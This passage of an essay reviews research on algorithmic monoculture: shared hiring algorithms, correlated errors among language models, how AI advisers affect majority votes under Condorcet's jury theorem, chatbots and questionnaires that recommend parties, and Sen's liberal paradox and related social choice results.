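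A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole social group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a group of ten gets nothing if the shared algorithm ranks them all at the bottom. Ninety different algorithms seem far less likely to all do that, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that they could exclude the group without ranking it last. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up with no job if each firm has a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any group of ten is equally likely to miss out under either system. A shared algorithm is worse than different ones if every algorithm is severely biased against some group, and safer if none is.

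They also consider whether polyculture is fairer because it gives everyone some chance of a job, whereas a fixed ranking settles the matter in advance. Giving everyone a chance may not make it fairer. If fairness calls for chances of 90% and 10% for two unequally qualified candidates, giving the job to the better one for certain is closer to that than tossing a coin.

### What four million applications show

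*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that about 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play online games and built a model for each job from how current staff played them. An applicant's results carried over to any other application within 330 days. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to look at.

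Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, only about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, again more than chance would explain. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Yet even the least successful applicant in the simulation would have got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models.

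Some of this agreement may be legitimate. If one applicant really is more capable than another, good employers will tend to agree about them without sharing anything. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict, but the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little to agree about. Jo (2026) makes the general point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish when an analyst picks a different baseline for how much agreement to expect. The hiring data are good evidence that employers using the same vendor repeatedly reject some people, but weaker evidence about how much of this happens because they share the vendor.

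The data also don't refute Hedden and Raghavan, whose concern is who ends up with a job. The pymetrics models only decide who gets past the first stage, and the number who pass isn't fixed. Someone the models reject ten times has never had a human look at their application, which may matter to them even if the number of jobs is the same. Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little unless it changes who gets hired.

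The data qualify their suggestion that discrimination should be easier to find and fix when all decisions come from one algorithm. The vendor's overall figures looked acceptable by the usual American standard, which compares groups' success rates. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6% of positions fell short of that standard for Black applicants. Having a single vendor made this check possible, but only because pymetrics agreed to share its records with independent researchers.

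### Effort and gaming

Another worry is that monoculture gives people less control over their prospects. In a varied market, a rejected applicant can improve their application and try somewhere that judges differently. If a central platform scores everyone once, trying again is pointless. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible shared algorithm would consider new qualifications and experience, so applicants could still improve their chances.

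They add that some of the control people have under polyculture is undesirable. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications improves an applicant's results under polyculture, because each firm offers another chance of acceptance, but makes no difference under monoculture. Students who apply to 15 or more American colleges are 2.5 times as likely to have gone to a private school. A shared standard therefore removes an advantage held mostly by people who can afford the fees.

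The opposite worry is that when every firm uses the same algorithm, people will learn to raise their scores without getting better at the job. Real improvement raises a person's score on every measure, but a trick that works on only one is more useful when every firm uses that one. Polyculture doesn't remove the temptation, since an applicant can still choose one firm and learn to beat its test. Averaging many tests into one score would probably help more, because a trick that works on only one of twenty tests barely changes the average. I expect this to hold only while the tests really differ.

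### Many advisers in one

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information most seriously. In the model by Peng and Garg, each firm's estimate of an applicant is the true value plus some random error. Under polyculture the errors are independent, and an applicant needs only one estimate above the bar to get a job. As the number of firms grows, the bar rises, and an applicant's best score out of many becomes a reliable guide to their true value. With enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm's judgment is poor. Under monoculture there is one error per applicant, and adding firms does nothing to correct it. (This depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common enough, the best score mostly reflects luck.)

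Real advisers don't make independent mistakes, which reduces the advantage of having many. Recruiters share prejudices, for example about accents and looks, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. In Peng and Garg's model, firms also can't choose their advisers. Real firms can, and a firm that finds good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks gains an edge over its rivals. The limit of 2 on the price of anarchy applies when firms can choose their advisers.

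One reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the outputs of many. If the ensemble gives each applicant the highest score that any of the separate algorithms would have given, it reproduces the good result for polyculture. Averaging the scores can often do better. Suppose 25 firms make estimates with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the average of their estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and every firm can use that average for every decision. Under polyculture, each firm uses only its own estimate.

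Hedden and Raghavan checked this with simulations of 1,000 candidates. The ensemble produced the best hires, polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse than both.

Hedden and Raghavan also simulated learning over time. Suppose everyone chooses between two options by picking whichever has done better so far in a shared record. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it and nobody finds out that it was better. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, polyculture identifies the better option more often. In hiring, firms can't all pick the same person, so even a monoculture has to try people lower on the list. Polyculture still beat an ordinary monoculture in their hiring simulation, but an ensemble chose better people than either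 and produced about as much knowledge as polyculture did. Real platforms also experiment on purpose, and small differences in what people want can be enough to keep neglected options in use.

An ensemble that pools hiring managers' judgments needs the managers to keep making them, which removes much of the reason for having an algorithm. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied the simpler option of training several models on the same data and hoping that they don't all fail the same person. This works when a failure comes from chance in the training process, because another run may go differently. Under a suitable stability condition, the risk that every model fails a given person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

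Getting several answers doesn't help when the data behind them are missing something. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose strengths look unusual on paper. A sample of 1,000 past employees has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case no model trained on the sample will learn to recognise those strengths, however many are trained. With 5,000 employees, the chance falls to 0.7%. In the town, asking the same assistant several times might catch a careless reading of the drainage survey, but it would not reveal a flood that the surveyors never recorded.

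### When the advised are citizens

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* extends the worry about monoculture from firms to people who consult the same three to five models before making up their minds.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that a crowd of thousands would then have little more variety than the handful of models advising it. How far that happens depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. But even at the same degree of similarity, the defence of monoculture is weaker for citizens than for firms.

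Any number of citizens can make the same choice. Two firms with the same ranking still hire different people, because the second cannot hire the first one's favourite, but all 12,000 residents can vote to sell the wood. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this kind of case and give film awards as an example. Every jury could honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would shut out more people than separate ones would. They expect competition to limit the damage, since viewers would soon stop watching ceremonies that all had the same winner, but residents have no audience to lose by agreeing with one another.

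Some public decisions resemble hiring. If the council has ten small grants to give away, ten groups will get them whichever adviser it uses, and the reply about fixed numbers applies in full. But if residents ask their assistants which problems are worth raising with the council, no fixed number of problems has to be raised. A problem that the shared adviser rates as minor may never come up, and the town would then lose some control of its agenda without anyone deciding to give it up.

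Residents also have less incentive than firms to look for something better. A firm that spots an overlooked candidate gets the whole benefit of hiring them. Suppose a resident could find the mistake in the drainage survey by giving up an evening she values at £50, and correcting it would save the town £240,000. Her share of the saving would be £20. Plenty of people would do it anyway, out of curiosity or public spirit, but the town can't count on the market pressure that Hedden and Raghavan rely on for firms.

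Finally, in the hiring models, every candidate has one true value, which is the same for every firm. That assumption allows one ranking to be more accurate than another, and both the theorem and the limit of 2 depend on it. Peng and Garg suspect that monoculture would do more harm if firms wanted different things, because a shared score gives less weight to strengths that only one firm needs. Residents can agree on the risk of flooding and still disagree about selling the wood, because one family needs a house and another walks there every morning. A shared adviser can estimate the flood risk more accurately than they can, and an ensemble can average twenty estimates of it. But the two families' wishes can't be averaged in the same way until the town decides how to weigh them against each other.

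## How similar AI advice is, and what that does to a majority vote

Averaging twenty AI assistants' estimates of a flood risk helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. If they all misread the same paragraph of a drainage survey, the average will contain the misreading too. Majority votes have the same weakness, because they are good at cancelling out mistakes only when people make them separately. The effect of AI advice on a vote therefore depends partly on how similar the advice is.

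### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks at questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

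Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known right choice. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly about 92% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. (Zero would mean no relation, and one would mean that they always failed on the same cases.)

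A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). So a resident who checks an answer with a rival company's assistant may learn little more than by trying another model from the same company.

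Adding five much weaker models doubled the equivalent number to 3.8, because weak and strong models failed on different cases. But this added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy. A majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Average correlations can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed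 on about 3% of questions, far more than their average correlation would predict, but this finding rests on 16 questions in one test and six in another.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates, where 30 answers from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing them made little difference. Faulty keys could matter more for models that are right 92% of the time, because a few wrong answers in the key would account for much of the remaining 8%.

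Other wrong answers are tempting. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia will say Sydney, wherever they learned geography. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking two models' agreement against how often models in general choose each wrong answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports one of the higher published figures, a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. It contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. The 0.77 needs particular caution because part of it results from defining an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two perfect forecasters would both give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads, so they would miss by the same amount in the same direction each time, and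 their errors would correlate perfectly.

Residents can't see these correlations, only whether the assistants agree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often independent advisers would disagree. Among 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, but there would be at least two advisers on each side 61% of the time. So if a large panel hardly ever splits on hard questions, there is reason to suspect shared errors.

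Asking one assistant the same question repeatedly is not a reliable check either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a test in which students asked models each hard science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 40 times in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in almost half of those cases.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

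Residents also ask for things that have no right answer, such as an opening line for a letter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per model to each request. They used a program to score how similar two responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a plot of the results seemed to show two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

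In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that the time metaphors fall into two groups. They obtained 2,150 of the original metaphors, from 43 models, and labelled what each compared time to. About 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The two-group description was therefore wrong, but these models look at least as uniform as it suggested. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested themselves.

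Schaeffer and colleagues' more damaging objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence.

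Nobody knows how much of this similarity is peculiar to AI, because neither team has a usable comparison with people. People have also long used the river as a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small test with human writers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the entries.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that it did little, and called for changes in how developers train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the method may not increase variety at all, but that rewording the request does, for instance by telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

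A more cautious wording of *Artificial Hivemind* would leave less to dispute. It would refer to two "visually prominent regions", treat the unrelated requests only as a guide to the scale, and present training as one part of the solution. In the town, a resident writing a single letter would have little reason to ask for an unusual one, so variety may not appear if people have to ask for it. Developers could ask for it for everyone in the standing instructions they give their models.

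### Similar answers and similar people

Similar answers make people more alike only if people adopt them, and there is less evidence about whether they do. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who could get ideas from a language model produced stories that readers found more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), by contrast, people who saw many AI-generated ideas collectively produced more varied ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative. Both experiments studied what people wrote rather than what they believed.

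*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined beliefs by tracking 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would predict, but no more than expected if the crowd was moving towards the truth. This is weak reassurance because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and considerably more accurate than the models.

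*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) had participants pass opinions around a network. The range of opinions stayed widest in the all-human network, while negative opinions disappeared from the mixed one. But the human and mixed networks each ran only once, so the difference could be chance. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a neutral assistant had more influence in groups of similar people. Language models played the people as well as the assistant, so this finding is a hypothesis to test on humans.

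Researchers have shown that models share many mistakes, but have not established how many people would vote on the basis of those mistakes. The calculations below therefore assume a figure.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result that people often cite in defence of majority rule. In Karge's account (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026), a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and judges independently, meaning that once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. Under these conditions, larger groups (of odd size, to avoid ties) are more likely to reach the correct answer, with a probability that approaches certainty as they grow.

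Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the drainage survey is sound, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 97.9% of the time. Now suppose some of them follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time instead of judging for themselves.

| Followers | Average individual accuracy | Majority right when the assistant is right | Majority right when it is wrong | Majority right overall |
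|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | – | – | 97.9% |
| 10 | 62.0% | 99.9% | 80.9% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 64.0% | 100.0% | 33.6% | 86.7% |
| 30 | 65.9% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 80.5% |

Following the assistant makes each person more likely to be right but the majority less likely to be. With 20 followers, for example, the majority is almost always right when the assistant is right, which is 80% of the time, but only about a third of the time when the assistant is wrong.

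When the assistant is wrong, everyone else has to outvote its followers. With 30 followers, at least 51 of the other 71 residents would have to be right, but on average only 42.6 are. If a share π of voters follow the assistant and the others are right with probability p, the correct answer can expect to win despite a wrong assistant only if

(1 − π) × p > ½

When p is 0.6, π must be less than one-sixth, or about 17 of the 101 residents. Karge gives the threshold in a more general form, Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the correct answer's lead among people who judge for themselves. Here Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or one-sixth.

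In a large electorate, the majority's accuracy drops sharply once the number of people following the assistant crosses the threshold. If 1,800 of the town's 12,000 residents follow it, the majority is right 99.8% of the time, but if 2,200 do, the majority is right 80.1% of the time, hardly more often than the assistant alone.

A shared adviser also makes it harder to correct a wrong decision with a second vote. Suppose the 101 residents vote twice, with 30 of them following the assistant each time, and everyone else forms a fresh opinion for the second vote. If the assistant's second answer is independent of its first, both votes go wrong about 4% of the time. If the assistant repeats any mistake it made the first time, that rises to 19%.

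### When a shared adviser does less harm

The table overstates how well the town would do without AI, because real residents already share newspapers, relatives and political parties. Karge shows that when one-sixth of voters follow an adviser who is exactly as accurate as they are, the correlation between any two votes is only 0.03. Few electorates can have a correlation that low. If the 30 followers had previously relied on a newspaper columnist who was right 70% of the time, the majority would have been right about 71% of the time, and switching to the assistant would raise this to 80.5%.

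Small groups have less accuracy to lose by relying on the assistant. If five residents judge independently, their majority is right only 68% of the time, so the group would be right more often if all five followed the assistant.

A sufficiently accurate assistant also solves the problem. For the 101 residents to do as well as they would without one, it must be right about 90% of the time if 10 of them follow it, 97% if 20 do and 98% if 30 do. Assistants may well be that accurate about the text of a planning rule, but forecasting flooding in a particular street is harder.

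Another remedy is for residents to use different assistants. Suppose the 30 followers split evenly among three assistants, each still right 80% of the time. If the assistants' errors are independent, the majority is right 96.2% of the time, almost as often as with no followers. The correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured would remove much of this benefit. If the three assistants give one common answer 56% of the time and independent answers otherwise, which produces that correlation, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

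Residents could also form their own judgment before they hear the assistant's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this for individual decisions. One person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues applied this rule to existing data from ten sets of tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

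People with advice did worse mainly because they stuck to their own opinions. When they had disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people with advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. The tiebreaker method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

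The method also has drawbacks. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Where people with AI advice had done worse than the AI alone, the method narrowed the gap but did not close it. It also did worse than AI advice with an explanation in a task where people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones.

In the same data, people who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer 20% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how readily people follow a mistaken adviser. If every resident consulted the same mistaken assistant and switched at that rate, the correct answer would still be likely to win as long as residents were right more than 62.5% of the time on their own. The residents in the example, at 60%, would fall just short.

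### Votes about what people want

All of this assumes that one option is correct. The question of whether the drainage survey is sound has a correct answer, but whether to sell the wood depends partly on what residents want. Residents who vote differently because they want different things are not making errors, and if 90% of them want to keep the wood, their agreement is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

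Shared errors still matter in such a vote, because people can misjudge which option will get them what they want. Suppose 6,300 residents would oppose the sale if they understood it fully, and 5,700 would support it. If one in ten on each side misreads the plans and votes the wrong way, 1,200 people have made a mistake, but the sale still fails by 6,240 votes to 5,760. Suppose instead that every assistant describes the new houses slightly too favourably. If this misleads one in ten opponents and no supporters, only 630 people have made a mistake, but the sale goes through by 6,330 votes to 5,670.

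A change in the votes doesn't prove that anything like this has happened. A resident who changes her mind after learning from her assistant how many local families are waiting for a home is voting on her own values with better information. Someone who sees only the vote totals couldn't distinguish her from a resident misled by a one-sided summary. Accuracy scores wouldn't help either, because there is no established right answer to how much a wood is worth.

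### Questionnaires and chatbots that recommend a party

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got some facts about voting wrong before the November 2026 midterm elections. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballot or even decide whom to vote for. Neither report shows how many votes changed, and such requests were a tiny share of the conversations Anthropic counted.

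Many Europeans already use an older kind of automated adviser, the voting advice application. These online questionnaires ask how far a user agrees with a list of policy statements and then name the candidates or parties whose answers are closest. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that 62% of eligible voters used one in Denmark's 2022 election, as did 20% of voters in Switzerland and 68% in Finland in 2023. In Denmark, 45% of users said they followed the advice, though some of them had presumably already meant to vote that way.

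Knudsen and colleagues examined how a leading Danish questionnaire turns answers into numbers to compare them. "Agree" and "strongly agree" are one step apart, and "agree" and "disagree" are two. Suppose a voter answers "agree" to four questions. One candidate strongly agrees on three and agrees on the fourth, a total distance of three steps. Another agrees on two and disagrees on two, a distance of four, so the questionnaire recommends the first. If "agree" and "strongly agree" were also two steps apart, the first candidate's distance would be six, and the questionnaire would recommend the second, who disagrees with the voter on half the questions.

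Nobody knows which spacing matches what people mean by their answers. In simulations using the candidates' real answers from 2026, doubling the gap changed the best-matching party for 21.9% of voters and the best-matching candidate for 37.7%. Wider gaps favoured moderate candidates and the Social Democrats, while narrower gaps favoured candidates with strong views and the green party Alternativet.

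Knudsen and colleagues estimate that the choice of spacing could shift between 4 and 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, and call this a loose upper bound. The estimate counts every switch between parties, including switches in opposite directions, and assumes that everyone who reports following the advice would change their vote whenever the advice changed. They also simulated voters by randomly altering candidates' answers, because the questionnaire's publisher keeps no record of users' answers.

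A chatbot can do the same job without a questionnaire. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election. These covered taxes and social spending, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to the person. The researchers asked Gemini which party each person should vote for, then compared its choice with the person's actual vote and with the choice of a simple formula, which picks the party closest to the person's views based on experts' ratings of where the parties stand.

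For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini suggested was a closer match on these three issues than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it was a worse match. The improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This counts in the chatbot's favour, since questionnaires mostly reach people who already follow politics. But voters also care about other issues and whether they trust a party, so a closer match on these three is not necessarily a better vote.

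Gemini agreed with the expert formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD more often than the formula did, to 29% of voters compared with about 20%, and the left-wing party Die Linke less often, to under 2% compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula matched with another party on the right. If one voter in ten had followed Gemini instead of the formula, the AfD's share of the vote would have been about one percentage point higher.

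Most of the individual recommendations matched the user at least as well as the user's actual vote did, so testing one user at a time would have revealed little wrong. The lean shows up only in the totals, and its cause is hard to find. Knudsen and colleagues could change one number in the Danish formula and see what happened, but Atkinson and Saproza can only suggest explanations, such as the amount of text about the AfD in Gemini's training data. The expert formula isn't neutral either, because it relies on the experts' view of each party, and different experts might have produced a different total.

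## Why protecting each person's choices does not settle the group's choice

Even if an assistant favoured no option and matched every resident with the one that suited them best, the town would have 12,000 answers about a single wood. It would still need a procedure to turn those answers into a decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such procedures, and several of its best-known results are proofs that no procedure can have every property people would like. One of these proofs applies even to choices that seem purely personal.

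### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered three requirements for the way a group decides:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure must work whatever preferences people have.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of options.

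In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain that a person is "decisive" over two options if the group must never choose the one that person likes less while the other is available. The two options should differ only in something private to that person, such as what they read.

Sen proved that no procedure can meet all three requirements. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he later called Prude and Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to.

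| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the group chooses that Prude reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it, and whether he reads it is his own affair, so the group should have chosen that nobody reads it. But Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that is his affair, so the group should have let him. Yet both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which returns the group to its first choice.

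The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither would object. Sen therefore suggested that liberty may depend less on the rules for making decisions than on people learning to respect one another's private choices.

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, want a firmer foundation than that. They hold that a person is free only if nobody else has the power to interfere with them at will. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List argues that this kind of freedom runs into a version of the same paradox, and that republicans can't easily escape it by assuming that awkward preferences won't occur, because the freedom they want must not depend on other people staying tolerant.

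Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, interpret the cycle differently, as a sign that people's choices are making others worse off, and they connect it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The connection is clear if Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Prude prefers not to read it and Lewd prefers to read it, regardless of what the other does. So only Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that only Prude did. Ana and Ben's forty-page submissions had the same structure.

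One solution Saari and Petron offer is to make a person decisive only when their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This works well if the externality is a flooded cellar, but it is less attractive if the externality is Prude's distress at what Lewd reads in private, because the most easily offended residents would then have the most control over everyone else.

### Waiving rights and exercising them

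The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. In Gibbard's system, Prude's right therefore lapses in this case, the group chooses that Prude reads the book, and the cycle disappears. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these rights alienable and notes that they are consistent with the Pareto principle and with unrestricted preferences. Gibbard's system respects unanimous preferences, but a right no longer guarantees its holder the result they prefer in their own private sphere.

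In practice, the waiver would be a bargain in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Two assistants could arrange this in seconds while each served its own user honestly. Enforcing it would be harder, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. In later work, Sen objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was actually reading. Enforcing the bargain could intrude on private life more than the original problem did.

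Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights are a way of ranking outcomes. In his account, people exercise their rights first, and each exercise fixes some feature of the world. The group then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If Prude leaves the book unread and Lewd reads it, the group has nothing left to decide. No one's rights are violated, but both people would prefer a different outcome. The per-user guarantee is close to Nozick's account, since it protects each person's decisions but doesn't cover how they combine.

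Later writers made Nozick's idea precise with game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. A person has a right if they are free to choose among their permitted actions. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that this definition fits ordinary ideas about rights better than Sen's does.

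Suppose Ana and Ben each choose a blue or a white shirt for the council meeting without knowing what the other will wear. Ana wants the shirts to match and Ben wants them to differ. Both wear blue. Ben would have preferred to be in white with Ana still in blue. Those two outcomes differ only in his own shirt, so by Sen's definition the group has violated his right. But nobody stopped Ben from wearing white, and he ended up in blue because he guessed wrong about Ana's shirt.

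Suppose Ana wants her shirt to match Ben's, and Ben wants them to differ. If each were decisive over every pair of outcomes that differed only in their own shirt, no outcome would be acceptable, because Ben's right would rule out matching shirts and Ana's would rule out different ones. This contradiction, which Gibbard also discovered, arises even without the Pareto principle. Modeling rights as game forms removes it, because both people can always choose a shirt.

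### Who decides what is private

Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that several natural versions of Sen's result, the clash between rights and unanimity, reappear when rights are defined as game forms. They also examine how a society decides who has which rights in the first place, a question the other replies leave open.

Their example is a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The smoker most wants to smoke, ideally with the other passenger gone. The non-smoker most wants clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the railway company lets people smoke freely, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the other passenger's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both sit in clean air. Both passengers have real choices and choose sensibly under either rule, but the company's choice of rule determines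 the outcome.

Sen made this point in a 1992 reply that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote. He argued that the important decisions concern which actions a game form permits and why, so "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'".

An assistant that leaves decisions to its user faces the same question, because it needs some idea of which decisions are the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude refers to decisions within a person's own life and purview. Planning law determines whether a householder's purview includes felling an oak on the boundary or paving over a garden that used to absorb rain, and the town makes or inherits that law collectively. If the town can no longer revise the division between private and public matters, assistants can keep respecting that division perfectly while it becomes steadily less suitable.

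### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Problems also arise when everyone decides the same public question. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, studied groups that must agree on reasons as well as a conclusion. Suppose three councillors accept that the town should sell the wood if and only if the site is safe from flooding and the new houses will be affordable.

| | Is the site safe? | Will the houses be affordable? | Should the town sell? |
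|---|---|---|---|
| **Councillor 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Councillor 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Councillor 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

In what is called the discursive dilemma, every councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for selling the wood and a majority rejects the sale. The council sells the wood if it votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but keeps it if it votes only on the conclusion, so whoever chooses the voting method determines whether the wood is sold.

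List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual judgments on linked questions like these into complete and consistent group judgments while also treating all members alike and deciding every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

An assistant that checked its user's reasoning for contradictions would find none here. Assistants could instead help by bringing people closer to agreement about the facts. If more than three-quarters of voters think the site is safe and more than three-quarters think the houses will be affordable, then more than half must think both, and the majority is consistent. But the assistants would also have to be right about the facts. A shared mistake in the drainage survey could produce equally large and consistent majorities that vote to build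 on a flood plain.

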